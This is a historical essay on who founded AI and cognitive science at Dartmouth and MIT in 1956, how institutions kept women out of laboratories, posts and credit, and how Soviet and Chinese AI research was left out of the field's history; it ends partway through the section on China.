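# Who founded AI and cognitive science, and the feminist critique of their universal claims

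## The founding of AI and cognitive science and their claims about all minds

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence, such as proving a theorem or answering a question. Cognitive science is the study of how minds perceive, remember, reason and use language, and it draws on psychology, linguistics, computer science and several other disciplines. Both fields took shape in the United States in the 1950s, and their researchers usually date them from two meetings in 1956, a summer project at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The scientists who met there were nearly all men, mostly from a few American universities and companies, and they wrote about thinking in general rather than the thinking of any particular group.

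Feminist philosophers and historians have since asked whether those facts are connected. When a small group of similar people decides what intelligence is, they may mistake their own habits of thought for everyone's, though they may also get it right. The same worry now extends to the people who design AI systems, prepare their data and judge the results.

### The Dartmouth summer project

In the mid-1950s the researchers who wanted to build thinking machines worked under several names, including cybernetics and automata theory, and agreed on little. John McCarthy, a young assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, hoped that a summer together would give them a direction. Three co-organisers joined him: Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow in mathematics and neurology at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories,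 a founder of the mathematical theory of information. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), the four asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a "2 month, 10 man study" and gave the field its name. The word "man" proves little by itself, since English speakers then often counted workers in men, whoever did the work.

The Rockefeller Foundation hesitated to fund the organisers. Hertog (2026), writing in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, reports that they requested $14,000 and got half of it, while the foundation's *Seventy Years After the Birth of AI, the Work Begins* gives the grant as $7,500. Hertog thinks the money was more than enough, but McCarthy, who had wanted the whole group to stay all summer, blamed the small grant and people's other commitments when most of them came for a few weeks, a few days or less.

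All this coming and going makes it hard to establish who was there, and McCarthy lost his own list. A well-known photograph shows only seven of the participants, whom UMBC (2025), a university in Maryland, identifies by name. The best record comes from the notebooks of Ray Solomonoff, who worked for a private research company in New York and was one of only three people to stay for the full eight weeks. Grace Solomonoff prints his list in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. Its twenty entries are nineteen named men and an unnamed friend of one of them. It omits Peter Milner, who is in the photograph, and a few other people who seem to have dropped in. Another participant, Trenchard More, listed thirty-two people, but he ranked them partly by interest and "suggested attendance", and he included some who never came.

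Neither list includes a name known to be a woman's, but at least one woman, Marvin Minsky's wife Gloria, commuted to Dartmouth and attended some of the sessions. Hertog's description of about twenty scientists, "all male", therefore fits the people whom the participants counted as participants, but not everyone who heard the discussions.

The organisers had filled the places largely with people they knew, or whose work they knew. Minsky pressed for Oliver Selfridge, whom he knew well, and recommended his friend Ray Solomonoff as a "best buy", partly because Solomonoff's constant note-taking would help with the final report. Every candidate Grace Solomonoff mentions was a man. Inviting people in this way can produce a list with no women, even without a rule against them, when few women hold the posts from which the organisers draw. In the 1950s, universities and laboratories made it hard for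 women to get such posts in many ways.

On a typical day between three and eight people turned up, and they never settled on a common project. As the journalist Cade Metz told The Dartmouth, the college's student newspaper, four of the participants went on to build the laboratories that led AI research for decades: McCarthy at Stanford, Minsky at MIT, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at Carnegie Mellon.

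### The MIT symposium

Less than a month after the Dartmouth project ended, a special interest group in information theory held a three-day symposium at MIT. The psychologist George Miller, then at Harvard, spoke on its second day, 11 September 1956. In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003) calls that day the "moment of conception" of cognitive science.

His reason concerns behaviourism, which had governed experimental psychology in the United States for decades. Behaviourists held that psychologists should study only behaviour, because nobody can observe mental events publicly. On 11 September, speaker after speaker discussed what happens inside the mind or brain. Newell and Simon presented a program that proved theorems in logic. Rochester and his collaborators had used the largest computer then available to test a theory of how groups of brain cells come to work together. The linguist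 Noam Chomsky presented his grammar, a system of rules meant to account for the structure of sentences. Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. He admits that he left convinced, more by intuition than by argument, that experimental psychology, linguistics and the computer simulation of thought were parts of a larger whole.

Miller chose the founding date in hindsight, and his own talk was on that day's programme. He also acknowledges that the revolution was local. Social and clinical psychologists had never stopped studying the mind, and neither had Frederic Bartlett in Cambridge, Jean Piaget in Geneva or A. R. Luria in Moscow.

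Every speaker Miller names was a man, though he does not name Rochester's collaborators. The only woman in his survey of the important work of 1956 is Jacqueline Goodnow, whose surname he gives as Goodenough. She wrote *A Study of Thinking* with Jerome Bruner and George Austin.

### What makes a claim universal

A universal claim is a statement about all human minds, or about intelligence as such, with no stated limit to a particular population. McCarthy and colleagues based their project on one, the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The words "every" and "any" include all features, and the conjecture does not limit "intelligence" by age, schooling, language or culture. Calling the idea a conjecture and adding "in principle" made it more tentative but did not narrow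 its scope.

The conjecture allows for people thinking differently. If two people solve a problem in different ways, a programmer could describe and simulate both. The assumption that people think alike enters later, when someone works out how a few people reason and presents the result as an account of human thought. McCarthy and colleagues leaned toward this assumption in one passage of the proposal, where they suggested that people do much of their thinking by following rules for combining words. They added at once that nobody had formulated the idea precisely or worked out examples.

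They chose four features of intelligence to start with: using language, forming abstractions and concepts, solving problems that only humans could then solve, and self-improvement. Their topics included nothing like calming a frightened child or noticing that a guest would like to leave, though these take intelligence too. They would count a machine as successful if it behaved in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving", but they did not specify who would judge this.

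Psychologists also made universal claims. Miller's most famous article, on "the magical number seven", also came out in 1956, and he describes its subject as limits on "our human capacity to process information". The Harvard Department of Psychology's *George Armitage Miller* likewise presents the result as a fact about "people", who could sort loudnesses or colours into about seven named categories. This may well be true of everyone. William Harvey discovered that blood circulates without needing a representative sample of humanity. But researchers have to test different populations to find out whether a limit on memory is more like the circulation of the blood or more like a taste in food, which varies between groups.

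### How human judgment gets into a machine

Symbolic AI, the early approach that Newell and Simon did most to establish, consists of programs that apply explicit rules to symbols standing for things and facts. Given the fact that a robin is a bird and the rule that every bird has wings, such a program can derive that a robin has wings. The theorem prover that Newell and Simon wrote with Cliff Shaw and showed at MIT worked in a similar way on mathematical logic. It rearranged strings of symbols by permitted steps toward a goal, using rules of thumb to choose which steps to try. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. People who build such systems have to define intelligence themselves, "rule-by-rule", as Metz put it to The Dartmouth.

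In machine learning, programmers write a procedure by which the system adjusts itself to fit examples, rather than writing most of the rules themselves. The examples are called training data. Often a person has given each example a label, which is the answer the system should give. For example, a company that wants to filter out insulting comments might collect 100,000 comments and pay people to label each one as insulting or harmless. The system then adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. Evaluation means testing a system on set tasks and scoring it against some standard. Here the company would run the filter on new comments and count how often its outputs matched the labels people had given them.

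Suppose the people who labelled the training comments mistook a community's ordinary speech for rudeness. The filter would learn their mistake. If similar people had also labelled the test comments, the evaluation would count the mistake as correct, and the company would see a high score.

Symbolic AI and machine learning both had supporters in 1956. The Dartmouth proposal has a section on networks of artificial neurons, and Arthur Samuel came to the project to talk about a program that learned to play checkers. Symbolic AI then dominated for decades, but since about 2010 neural networks, which are machine learning systems loosely modelled on nerve cells, have taken over. This changed whose judgment shapes a system. A symbolic program depends on the judgment of whoever writes its rules, while a learning system depends on the judgment of the people who produce, select and label its training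 data and those who choose the test.

### Four questions to keep apart

Critics and defenders of the founders often mix up at least four questions without noticing, and each question needs its own kind of evidence.

- Who was kept out? Admission rules, hiring records and lists of authors bear on this. From the Dartmouth lists one can learn who was absent, but not why.
- Whose minds did the researchers study? The answer depends on who sat in the experiments, or whose reasoning the programmers copied. A laboratory with as many women as men can still test nobody but its own students.
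- Were the resulting theories wrong? Only tests of the theories can settle that. A theory from a narrow sample may hold for everybody, and one from a broad sample may be false.
- Would different people have produced different theories? This is the hardest of the four, because nobody can run 1956 again with another guest list.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A university that shut women out wronged them even if every theory its professors published was true. Showing that a theory fails outside the United States does not show that a woman, or a researcher from Lagos, would have avoided the error.

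The Dartmouth workshop offers a little evidence on the fourth question, and that evidence is mixed. The participating scientists were all men in similar professions, but they disagreed about nearly everything. When McCarthy asked them in August about working on chess together, Minsky was "very much against" it and Rochester preferred solving problems from a probability textbook. McCarthy distrusted probabilistic methods, while Ray Solomonoff, the son of Russian Jewish immigrants, was the only participant who worked entirely on them.

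Individuals made a difference. Minsky later wrote that Ray Solomonoff's symbolic scheme "completely replaced my older approach", which had been to make neural networks learn. He wrote this in a memorial to a friend, so it should be read with some caution, though he repeated the point in a discussion that Grace Solomonoff recorded in 2011. If someone else had taken Solomonoff's place at Dartmouth, Minsky, one of the most influential people in the field, might have stayed with neural networks for longer. He might not have, since the two men were already friends and could have talked elsewhere. Whether such differences follow sex, class or nationality is a separate question.

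Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed, holds that social position shapes what people can know, and that people in some disadvantaged positions can, with effort, come to understand certain matters better than others do. If this is right, the institutions that kept such people out of a science wronged them and also deprived the science of knowledge, or at least criticism, that those who remained were badly placed to supply.

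## How women were kept out of laboratories, posts and credit

By 1956 a woman could study for a doctorate in psychology at Yale, or at Harvard through its sister college Radcliffe, and MIT had admitted women since the 1870s. A general ban on women therefore does not explain that year's guest lists. But to build a research career, a scientist also needs money, a laboratory, a paid post, colleagues willing to talk about the work, and her name on the results. A university could withhold any of these from a woman after admitting her.

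Eleanor Gibson (1910–2002) faced nearly all of these obstacles. She was an experimental psychologist who studied how people and animals learn to perceive, and her methods became part of cognitive science. Two accounts of her career disagree on some details. She gave one herself, at 87, to the Society for Research in Child Development in *SRCD Oral History Interview* (1998). The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who trained with her, wrote the other, a memoir titled *Eleanor Jack Gibson* (2023).

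### Admission and money

Yale accepted Gibson for doctoral study in 1934, during the Depression, but gave fellowships and housing only to men. She could not afford the tuition. Smith College, the women's college where she had studied and was teaching, gave her a $325 scholarship. Tuition was $300, which left $25 toward a year's room and board.

Gibson had funding for one year, so she completed all her coursework in that year, along with two language examinations and one in statistics. She then returned to Smith, where she ran her thesis experiments while teaching full-time, with six classes a year. She received her doctorate in 1938. Yale's rule therefore deprived her of most of the time that a male student would have spent in Yale's laboratories, and without Smith it might have kept her from getting the degree. She told her granddaughter that going to a women's college "saved my life".

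A generation later, marriage could still count against an applicant. The psychologist Rhona Weinstein recalls that when her professor in Montreal called Yale on her behalf, the chair of psychology answered, "We've got so many wives here." Some senior men doubted that women could do experiments. Edwin Boring, who headed psychology at Harvard for many years, told an interviewer that women "don't make experimentalists" (quoted in Baigelman, *They Always Do What They Ought To Do*, 2018). Even a woman who got into a department could find that nobody there wanted to supervise her.

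### Access to laboratories

Gibson had gone to Yale to work with animals, and she asked Robert Yerkes, who kept chimpanzees there, to be her adviser. He got up, held his office door open and told her he had no women in his laboratory. The department's chairman then told her she couldn't expect an important professor to take her and should try the younger men. She couldn't experiment on children either, because Arnold Gesell, Yale's leading child psychologist, disapproved of such experiments no matter who did them.

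That left Clark Hull, an equally important professor, who did take her. Hull explained learning through conditioned reflexes and accepted only students who worked within his system, which Gibson doubted. According to *Eleanor J Gibson*, an entry in the online archive Psychology's Feminist Voices, she put her ideas into behaviourist vocabulary so that Hull would approve the thesis. She never regretted the training, but Yerkes had largely decided what she would work on, and she did not get to run her own experiments on farm animals until she was about forty.

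Naomi Weisstein (1939–2015) met a similar refusal at Harvard in the early 1960s. Her 1977 essay about it, which Srigyan (2024) summarises, takes its title from a chairman's question: "How can a little girl like you teach a great big class of men?" On her first day, the head of the department told the new women students that they ought to be wives and mothers (Psychology's Feminist Voices, *Naomi Weisstein*).

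For her dissertation on vision, Naomi Weisstein needed a tachistoscope, a machine that flashes images for a few thousandths of a second. Harvard wouldn't let her use the one it had, saying that the male students needed it more and that she would probably break it. In the CWLU Herstory Project's *The Life and Work of Naomi Weisstein*, her friend Virginia Blaisdell remembers Weisstein agreeing that she would probably have broken it, since the machines broke all the time.

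Weisstein's husband Jesse Lemisch blamed Jerome Bruner for the refusal in *Remarks on Naomi Weisstein* (1997), a speech credited to them both. If Lemisch is right, Bruner shut Weisstein out even though he worked closely with another woman, his co-author Jacqueline Goodnow. All these accounts come from Weisstein and people close to her, and they differ over details such as the year. Other women's memories of Harvard make them easier to believe. Blue Stocking's *Evidence and Reason, My Heroes and Guides* (2008) reports that a Harvard library also kept Weisstein out, on the grounds that women distracted the men. In Harvard Magazine's *Birth of a Feminist* (2005), a member of Radcliffe's class of 1958 recalls that staff threw women out of the undergraduate library as "trespassers".

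Yale lent Weisstein its tachistoscope, and she finished her doctorate in 1964, after two and a half years according to *Weisstein, Naomi* in the archival catalogue SNAC. Harvard's refusal can hardly have delayed her much, but it meant she did her research in another city, away from the people who were supposed to be teaching her.

Rhoda Unger, who was in the same cohort, didn't see any of this as discrimination at the time. In *Interview with Rhoda Kesler Unger* (2006), she says she and the few other women avoided Weisstein, whom they considered a "trouble maker", and that she blamed her own difficulties on being mediocre. She later apologised. If many women reasoned as Unger did, a lack of complaints from those years is very weak evidence that women were treated fairly.

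### Employment rules

Many American universities had anti-nepotism rules, which stopped them from employing close relatives together. The rules were meant to keep professors from finding jobs for their families. They formally treated husbands and wives alike, but a university usually wanted the husband first and then could not hire his wife.

This happened to Eleanor Gibson in 1949, when Cornell offered a full professorship to her husband, James, a leading psychologist of perception. When he asked about a job for her, he was told there were "no wives on the faculty here". They went anyway because James needed graduate students and a bigger laboratory, and Eleanor gave up a secure post at Smith. Cornell made her a research associate, unpaid according to Spelke, though Gibson remembered earning $1,000 a year for part-time work. She had no laboratory, could not admit her own students, and could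 work only where a professor would let her.

Gibson worked at Howard Liddell's "behavior farm", where he studied what he called experimental neurosis. Liddell's brother-in-law managed the farm, which the anti-nepotism rules evidently did not prevent. Liddell gave sheep and goats a signal and then a shock that they could not avoid, and he took their frantic movements for signs of neurosis. Gibson thought the animals were simply trying to get away. She compared some that could not avoid the shock with others that could avoid it by lifting a leg. The second group searched sensibly, trying one movement after another until they found the one that worked. A conference accepted her paper on this, and Liddell, who by her account had contributed nothing, offered to present it for her, but she declined.

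Gibson then designed her own study of mothering. Goats usually bear twins, so she could raise one kid from each pair with a foster mother, another kid or a human, and leave its twin on the farm with the mother as a control. Because twins share much of their heredity, comparing them would show the effect of upbringing. When she came in after Easter, the control animals were gone. Gibson said the farm manager had given them to people as Easter presents for their children. In Spelke's version, he had given them away for holiday dinners. When Gibson protested that she could no longer observe them, the manager said he could tell her what they would have done.

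Gibson quit and never went back to the question. Spelke thinks the study would have come out nearly ten years before Harry Harlow's famous experiments on infant monkeys, and with a better design. That estimate is generous, since nobody finished the experiment. A careless manager could have ruined a man's experiment too, but a professor with his own laboratory could have given the manager orders or started again with the next spring's kids. Gibson could only leave, because she was there only as long as Liddell allowed it.

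Gibson's best-known work depended on a colleague in the same way. Richard Walk came to Cornell in 1957 with a rat laboratory, and he and Gibson built the "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with patterned material just beneath it on one side and a visible drop on the other. They put 36 crawling babies on a board across the middle while their mothers called to them. Twenty-seven moved off the board, and only three of those crawled over the drop. Most babies who can crawl, then, can see depth. Walk left Cornell in 1959 and his laboratory closed, which ended Gibson's animal research. She spent much of the next decade studying how children learn to read, which did not require a laboratory.

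Cornell gave her a half-time professorship in 1966, after an outside grant took over James's salary and the rule no longer applied to her. The National Academy of Sciences elected her in 1971, which she suspected embarrassed the university. In 1972, at 61, she got a full-time chair and the infant laboratory she "had always wanted". Cornell's retirement rules ended the appointment three years later, but she kept the laboratory until 1987 by funding it entirely from grants. Spelke calls her life extraordinarily productive and remarkably happy, but for more than twenty years what she studied depended on who would lend her laboratory space.

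Weisstein faced an anti-nepotism rule at the University of Chicago, where Lemisch was on the history faculty. Her friend Heather Booth, then a student there, recalls that the rule kept Weisstein from a full professorship while two brothers named Levi were dean and professor. According to Lemisch and Weisstein, Chicago fired her in 1966. She then negotiated for a laboratory at Loyola University and went on to show how the visual system fills in parts of objects that the eye cannot see. In 1968 she presented *Psychology Constructs the Female*, which argued that psychologists had no good evidence for their theories of women. She wanted better science, and in *Power, Resistance, and Science* (1992) she was still defending scientific method against feminists who had given up on it.

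### Daily treatment at MIT

By the 1980s American law forbade universities to discriminate by sex in the ways that Yale and Harvard had. *Barriers to Equality in Academia* (1983) describes the treatment of women who already had places at MIT, as graduate students and research staff in its Laboratory for Computer Science and its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Most of what it describes broke no rule that a student could easily invoke. The women began to meet every week in the autumn of 1981, and they drew up a list of incidents and remarks that they considered representative, worded to hide who was involved. The computer science faculty discussed the list at two meetings in April 1982. In May the women sent a revised version to all faculty, staff and graduate students in the area, and they built the report around it.

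Many of the incidents in the MIT report concern work. A male student repeatedly pushed a woman away from the group's one shared machine so that he could use it, and did not do this to men. Men ignored women's technical questions and then answered the same questions from a man. A woman who asked for research work got a paper to proofread. One professor said he disliked supervising women because they cried when he criticised them. Other incidents are sexual. Faculty members invited women to dinner after technical conversations, one of them rubbed a student's neck while she sat typing, and male students sent obscene mail over the computer system.

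The women argued that these incidents did their damage through repetition, though each might look minor to someone who heard about it once. Graduate students learn a great deal from informal talk, but many of the men took a friendly question for romantic interest, so some of the women stopped asking. One stopped joining the technical "bull sessions" and thought she was missing part of her education. A student who wanted to leave a bad research group often had no other group to join, because only one professor worked on her subject. Some of the women left MIT without finishing their degrees.

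The list has no counts, so readers cannot tell how many women had each experience or how often men had similar ones. Peter Elias, the department's associate head for computer science, wrote that more complaints of this kind came from computer science than from the rest of the department, and he thought that its layout and working habits might be partly to blame.

The enrolment figures in the report's appendix cover ten years of graduate students in electrical engineering and computer science, which formed a single department.

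| Autumn | Women in computer science | Share of its students | Women in the rest of the department | Share of its students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 7 | 6.0% | 5 | 1.6% |
| 1977 | 14 | 10.2% | 15 | 4.4% |
| 1981 | 13 | 8.8% | 48 | 11.5% |
| 1982 | 19 | 12.1% | 48 | 11.8% |

The number of women in computer science had grown much more slowly than in the rest of the department, as the women emphasised, but computer science had started from a higher share. Its numbers were also so small that a few arrivals or departures changed the percentage a lot. There were 20 women in 1980 and 13 a year later. Elias made a more informative comparison. Computer science had almost twice the rest of the department's share of women among undergraduates, but about the same share among graduate students, so women were leaving between the two stages. The laboratories' reputation may have put them off, as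 Elias feared, or they may have found good jobs in industry.

Elias was "surprised and dismayed" by the list, and he urged his colleagues not to put it down to oversensitivity. Most men who responded were sympathetic, at least at first. One professor, David Reed, wrote that he had learned a lot and admitted that he had once sent a crude message over the system in anger. Some men began meeting regularly to discuss their own behaviour. Others accused the women of making embarrassing private matters public or of quoting incidents out of context, and in a few cases the harassment got worse. The secretaries also complained, because several items on the original list demeaned them. The women who had written it hadn't noticed this, and they removed those items. Elias believed that people had become more sensitive by the end, but nobody measured this, and Reed had heard that several of the women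 planned to leave after their master's degrees.

### Credit, and five women who shaped the fields

Women also lost credit for the work they managed to do. The MIT women wrote that colleagues attributed their contributions to men, and one described a man answering a question about her research with her own analysis. Yet several women shaped early AI and cognitive science, and their posts and reputations varied a good deal.

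Margaret Masterman, a philosopher who had studied with Ludwig Wittgenstein, founded the Cambridge Language Research Unit in the mid-1950s. She tried to make computers translate by using a thesaurus, so that a program could choose between a word's senses based on the meanings of the words around it. She directed the unit for decades, but it was not part of the university and depended on grants. Yorick Wilks, who had worked with her, later argued that other researchers rediscovered many of her ideas without knowing they were hers.

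Karen Spärck Jones began her career in Masterman's unit. In 1972 she published a way to weight search words, now called inverse document frequency. If a collection has N documents and n of them contain a word, the word's weight is roughly the logarithm of N/n, so a rare word such as "heron" counts for far more than "the". Search engines came to rely on the idea. She won her field's major prizes, but Cambridge kept her on short-term research money for much of her career and made her a professor only in 1999, when she was in her sixties. Her husband, Roger Needham, had headed the Computer Laboratory where she worked, an arrangement Cornell would not have allowed the Gibsons in 1949.

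Jacqueline Goodnow, an Australian who earned her doctorate at Radcliffe, worked on Bruner's project at Harvard as a researcher without a faculty post. *A Study of Thinking* reports experiments in which people looked at cards that differed in features such as shape and colour, and traces the strategies they used to work out which features defined a concept. Her name is second of three on the title page, so she had formal credit from the start. She eventually became a professor at Macquarie University in Sydney.

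Cynthia Solomon came to MIT in the early 1960s as Marvin Minsky's secretary and taught herself to program in Lisp, the main language of AI research. She then created Logo, a programming language for children, with Wallace Feurzeig and Seymour Papert at the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman, and later worked on it at MIT's AI laboratory. Popular accounts often name only Papert as Logo's creator.

Margaret Boden had the most conventional career of the five and received full credit for her work. She taught philosophy at the University of Sussex from 1965. *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977) was one of the first thorough assessments of the field by a philosopher. She became a professor and the founding dean of Sussex's School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences.

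So the exclusion was not total, and describing the early fields as the work of men alone excludes these women again. But these are women who succeeded, so their careers can't show how many others gave up. Only Boden rose through ordinary faculty posts from early on. The others did their best-known work in a grant-funded unit, a temporary research position or a company.

The vision scientist Suzanne McKee writes in *Envisioning a Woman Scientist* (2023) that she was lucky in her timing, because by the mid-1960s women were being encouraged to pursue serious scientific careers. Weisstein worked in the same field, but Chicago fired her in 1966. Both women may be right, since much depended on the institution. McKee spent her career at an institute she found especially supportive of a scientist with children, though her post there, too, depended on grants.

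### Were these barriers peculiar to AI and cognitive science?

Most of the barriers women faced in computer science were not specific to that field. Harvard had no woman professor in any subject until 1948, when it appointed the historian Helen Maud Cam to a chair created for a woman, according to STATUS, a newsletter on women in astronomy. The physicist Maria Goeppert Mayer spent years in unpaid or part-time posts at universities that employed her husband before she won a Nobel Prize in 1963. In *Why Women in Science Are Still Controversial after Thirty Years*, a biologist recalls that in 1968 a Stanford department told her it did not normally offer places to married women, who would only have children and "waste" their education. Women in computer science at MIT wrote in the introduction to their report that most of their problems were not specific to computer science at MIT. In 1973 their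 field had a larger share of women than the rest of its department.

The barriers may have affected the science of the mind in a particular way, because the people a department hires can change which minds it studies. Boring at Harvard and his teacher Edward Titchener at Cornell kept child development out of their psychology departments because they held, following the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, that only a trained adult could observe his own sensations properly, so children were no use as subjects. At Cornell the people who studied children worked in a different school, and by Gibson's account the psychologists scorned them. She got to know them through the reading project and told her colleagues that they were first-rate. When Cornell finally hired her, she became the psychology department's first developmental psychologist, and she won a training grant that paid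 for graduate students in both departments.

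## How research outside the West was left out of AI's founding and its history

Yale and Harvard kept women away from laboratories in the same building, but most of the world's scientists in the 1950s and 1960s, men included, had no AI laboratory in their country. Some still did related work in Moscow, Beijing or Bombay, and they get little space in most histories of AI.

Such neglect can have different causes. Researchers may be unable to take part. The authorities would not let the Chinese engineer Jiang Xinsong travel, for example, so other people presented his papers at conferences abroad. Researchers may also publish in a language that researchers at the leading laboratories do not read. Or historians may leave out work that foreigners knew about at the time. More than a hundred Americans went to an AI conference in Soviet Georgia in 1975, so ignorance can't be the only reason Soviet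 AI is so little known.

### Money, machines, borders and language

Most of the money for early AI came from the American military. In the 1950s military agencies supplied about 80% of the US government's research funding, and a disproportionate share went to MIT and Stanford, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM. In the 1960s the Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly outspent all the world's other funders of AI combined, and it again gave most of its AI money to those two universities. ARPA awarded this money without formal competitions. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, had taught at MIT, funded MIT lavishly and then rejoined its faculty. Even a good department in Ohio had little chance of such a grant, so access depended partly on whom researchers knew, as it had at Dartmouth.

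The money mattered because AI researchers needed computers. Raj Reddy, an Indian engineer who worked for IBM in Australia in the early 1960s, described the prices to John Markoff (2018) in *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Raj Reddy*. An IBM 1401 with four kilobytes of memory cost about $300,000. As a student at Stanford, Reddy had a computer to himself from six in the evening until eight in the morning, at a time when an hour on such a machine cost about $1,000. Few universities anywhere could give a student more than $10,000 worth of computing a night.

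The Cold War made travel and cooperation harder but did not stop them. John McCarthy visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s. *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (Kirtchik, 2023) traces later contacts through the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The field's main international conference met in Tbilisi in 1975, and 220 foreign scientists attended. Two years later Soviet researchers spent two weeks touring MIT, Stanford, IBM and other American centres. Cooperation slowed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and sent the physicist Andrei Sakharov into exile.

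Language slowed the exchange of ideas, and it still affects what historians find. For *AI in China*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues first searched Google for the Chinese term for artificial intelligence. They found articles from 1979 to 1988, which suggested that China had simply imported the subject from the West. When they searched a Chinese academic database instead, they found 2,161 papers published by the end of 1990, the earliest from the 1950s, about twenty years before the first Google results. The database has gaps and shows some foreign papers under Chinese titles, so the total is not an exact count of Chinese research.

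### The Soviet dispute over thinking machines

In the early 1950s Soviet philosophy journals and popular magazines denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". The state kept building computers anyway because the military wanted them. After Stalin's death cybernetics became respectable, but people still argued about whether a machine could think. Kirtchik emphasises that the doubters included many scientists who were enthusiastic about computers, as well as party philosophers.

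They argued mainly that computers only calculate, while people create, and that thinking is social. A child learns to think from other people, with a language and tools that earlier generations made, so they said a scientist who studies a single brain misses most of what makes thought possible. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky had worked out a social theory of child development before the war, and it still dominated Soviet psychology in the 1960s.

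The engineer and science fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov argued against thinking machines in a 1961 story, "Game". In it, 1,400 young mathematicians gather in a stadium and pass zeros and ones to each other according to fixed rules. The organiser later tells them that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, which none of them had realised. The organiser concludes that a machine cannot think, since its parts understand even less than the mathematicians did. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument, which became famous as the "Chinese room", about a man who follows rules for handling Chinese characters without understanding them. Searle may never have heard of Dneprov's story.

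An obvious objection is that the stadium as a whole might understand Portuguese even though nobody in it does, just as a person understands Portuguese although no single brain cell does. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave a basis for this objection in a lecture the same year, when he argued that a system of very many elements, each doing only arithmetic, can acquire new properties. He also argued that scientists could in principle model the mind, though he called himself "a big sceptic" about doing so in practice. The Soviet public therefore had the argument and a good answer to it nearly twenty years before Searle's paper.

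Soviet critics of thinking machines disagreed with the Americans about what was true of all minds, but they were equally confident in making universal claims. Like McCarthy's conjecture, their claim that "human thinking is social" was not limited to any population.

### AI as a way to manage ports and railways

The Soviet Academy of Sciences got its first official AI body in 1973, thanks largely to Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general who wanted to use computers to run the economy better. He never accepted that machines would think. In 1986 he told the Academy that AI "in the literal sense of the word does not exist", while asking it to set up a council on the subject.

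The leading theorist was a mathematician with the same surname, Dmitry Pospelov. He and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin criticised the General Problem Solver, a later program by Newell and Simon. That program starts with a situation, a goal and a set of permitted steps, and it chooses steps that seem to bring the goal closer. Pushkin and Dmitry Pospelov compared this to finding a way through a maze that somebody else has built. They argued in 1972 that people doing real work rarely get a list of options in advance. They proposed a machine called a "giromat", a word they took from a novel by Stanisław Lem. It would build a model of its surroundings in its memory and then work out the available paths itself.

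Dmitry Pospelov developed this into "situational management", a method for controlling systems such as a seaport or a city. Nobody can write a port's purpose as a formula, no two ports are alike, and the people who work there make their own choices. He therefore wanted programs to describe situations in something close to ordinary language, with values such as "very far" and "quite far", and to reason approximately, as people do. He drew on Pushkin's studies of railway dispatchers for this.

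Newell and Simon had asked what steps a person takes to solve a given problem, while Dmitry Pospelov asked how people keep a large organisation running when nobody can fully describe it. The two questions led to different ideas of what belonged in AI. Americans treated chess as a central AI problem, but Soviet AI researchers said that Kaissa, a Moscow program that won the world computer chess championship, belonged to operations research because it searched through moves without imitating a human player. The work of Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, fitted their idea of AI much better because he tried to program the way a chess master thinks. He never produced a competitive chess program, but in 1979 he proposed using his model to plan repairs at power stations.

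This contrast has limits. Simon had studied how organisations make decisions before he worked on computers, and in 1960 he predicted that machines would soon be able to do every human job in an organisation. Dmitry Pospelov exchanged ideas with Lotfi Zadeh, an American born in Soviet Azerbaijan who also worked on reasoning with vague terms.

Situational management led to some trials in industry, management and medicine, but Soviet AI remained more speculative than American AI. Germogen Pospelov counted about 250 people in the Soviet field in 1986, when the United States probably had several thousand. The Soviet researchers also had worse computers. It is therefore unclear from their modest results whether they asked poor questions or only lacked the means to answer them.

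Soviet AI researchers also kept some of their own colleagues out. At the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed a mathematical theory of when a machine that has learned from examples will also do well on new ones, which later became a foundation of machine learning. But the AI organisers regarded statistical learning as a separate subject, and the two men did not belong to the Academy's AI bodies or take part in the Soviet AI congresses of the 1970s. A historian who looked only for Soviet work labelled "AI" would miss what was probably the most important Soviet contribution to today's systems.

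The Soviet Union was only partly "non-Western". Marxism came from Germany, and Soviet mathematicians belonged to a European tradition. Aksel Berg, the senior figure in Soviet cybernetics, sat on the Tbilisi conference's international committee with McCarthy and Minsky. Moscow also ruled Georgia and Ukraine, where some of this work took place. The Soviet case is good evidence that a rival political system can lead researchers to different questions, but much weaker evidence of how people think outside Europe.

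### China

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who later founded cybernetics, spent a year at Tsinghua University in Beijing from 1935, as Wang recounts in *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics*. After the 1949 revolution, Chinese scientists turned to the Soviet Union, whose experts helped them build China's first electronic computer, the 103, in 1958. Two years later, Cao and colleagues write, the Soviet Union recalled its experts, who took most of their documents and equipment with them. The Cultural Revolution stopped most scientific research between 1966 and 1976.

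ChinaTalk's *China's Robotics Dream Began in 1972* describes how Jiang Xinsong designed memory units for early Chinese computers, called for political reforms, and was soon doing hard labour in the countryside. In 1972 he and two colleagues read everything they could find on AI in their institute's reading room and petitioned Beijing to invest in it for use in steel mills and factory robots. Marxism had led Soviet researchers to redefine AI, but Chinese radicals used it to condemn the whole subject as "idealist pseudoscience". In Marxist vocabulary, an idealist puts mind before matter, and the radicals thought that talk of manufacturing intelligence did the same. They also cited Soviet academicians' enthusiasm for AI as proof that those academicians were traitors to communism.

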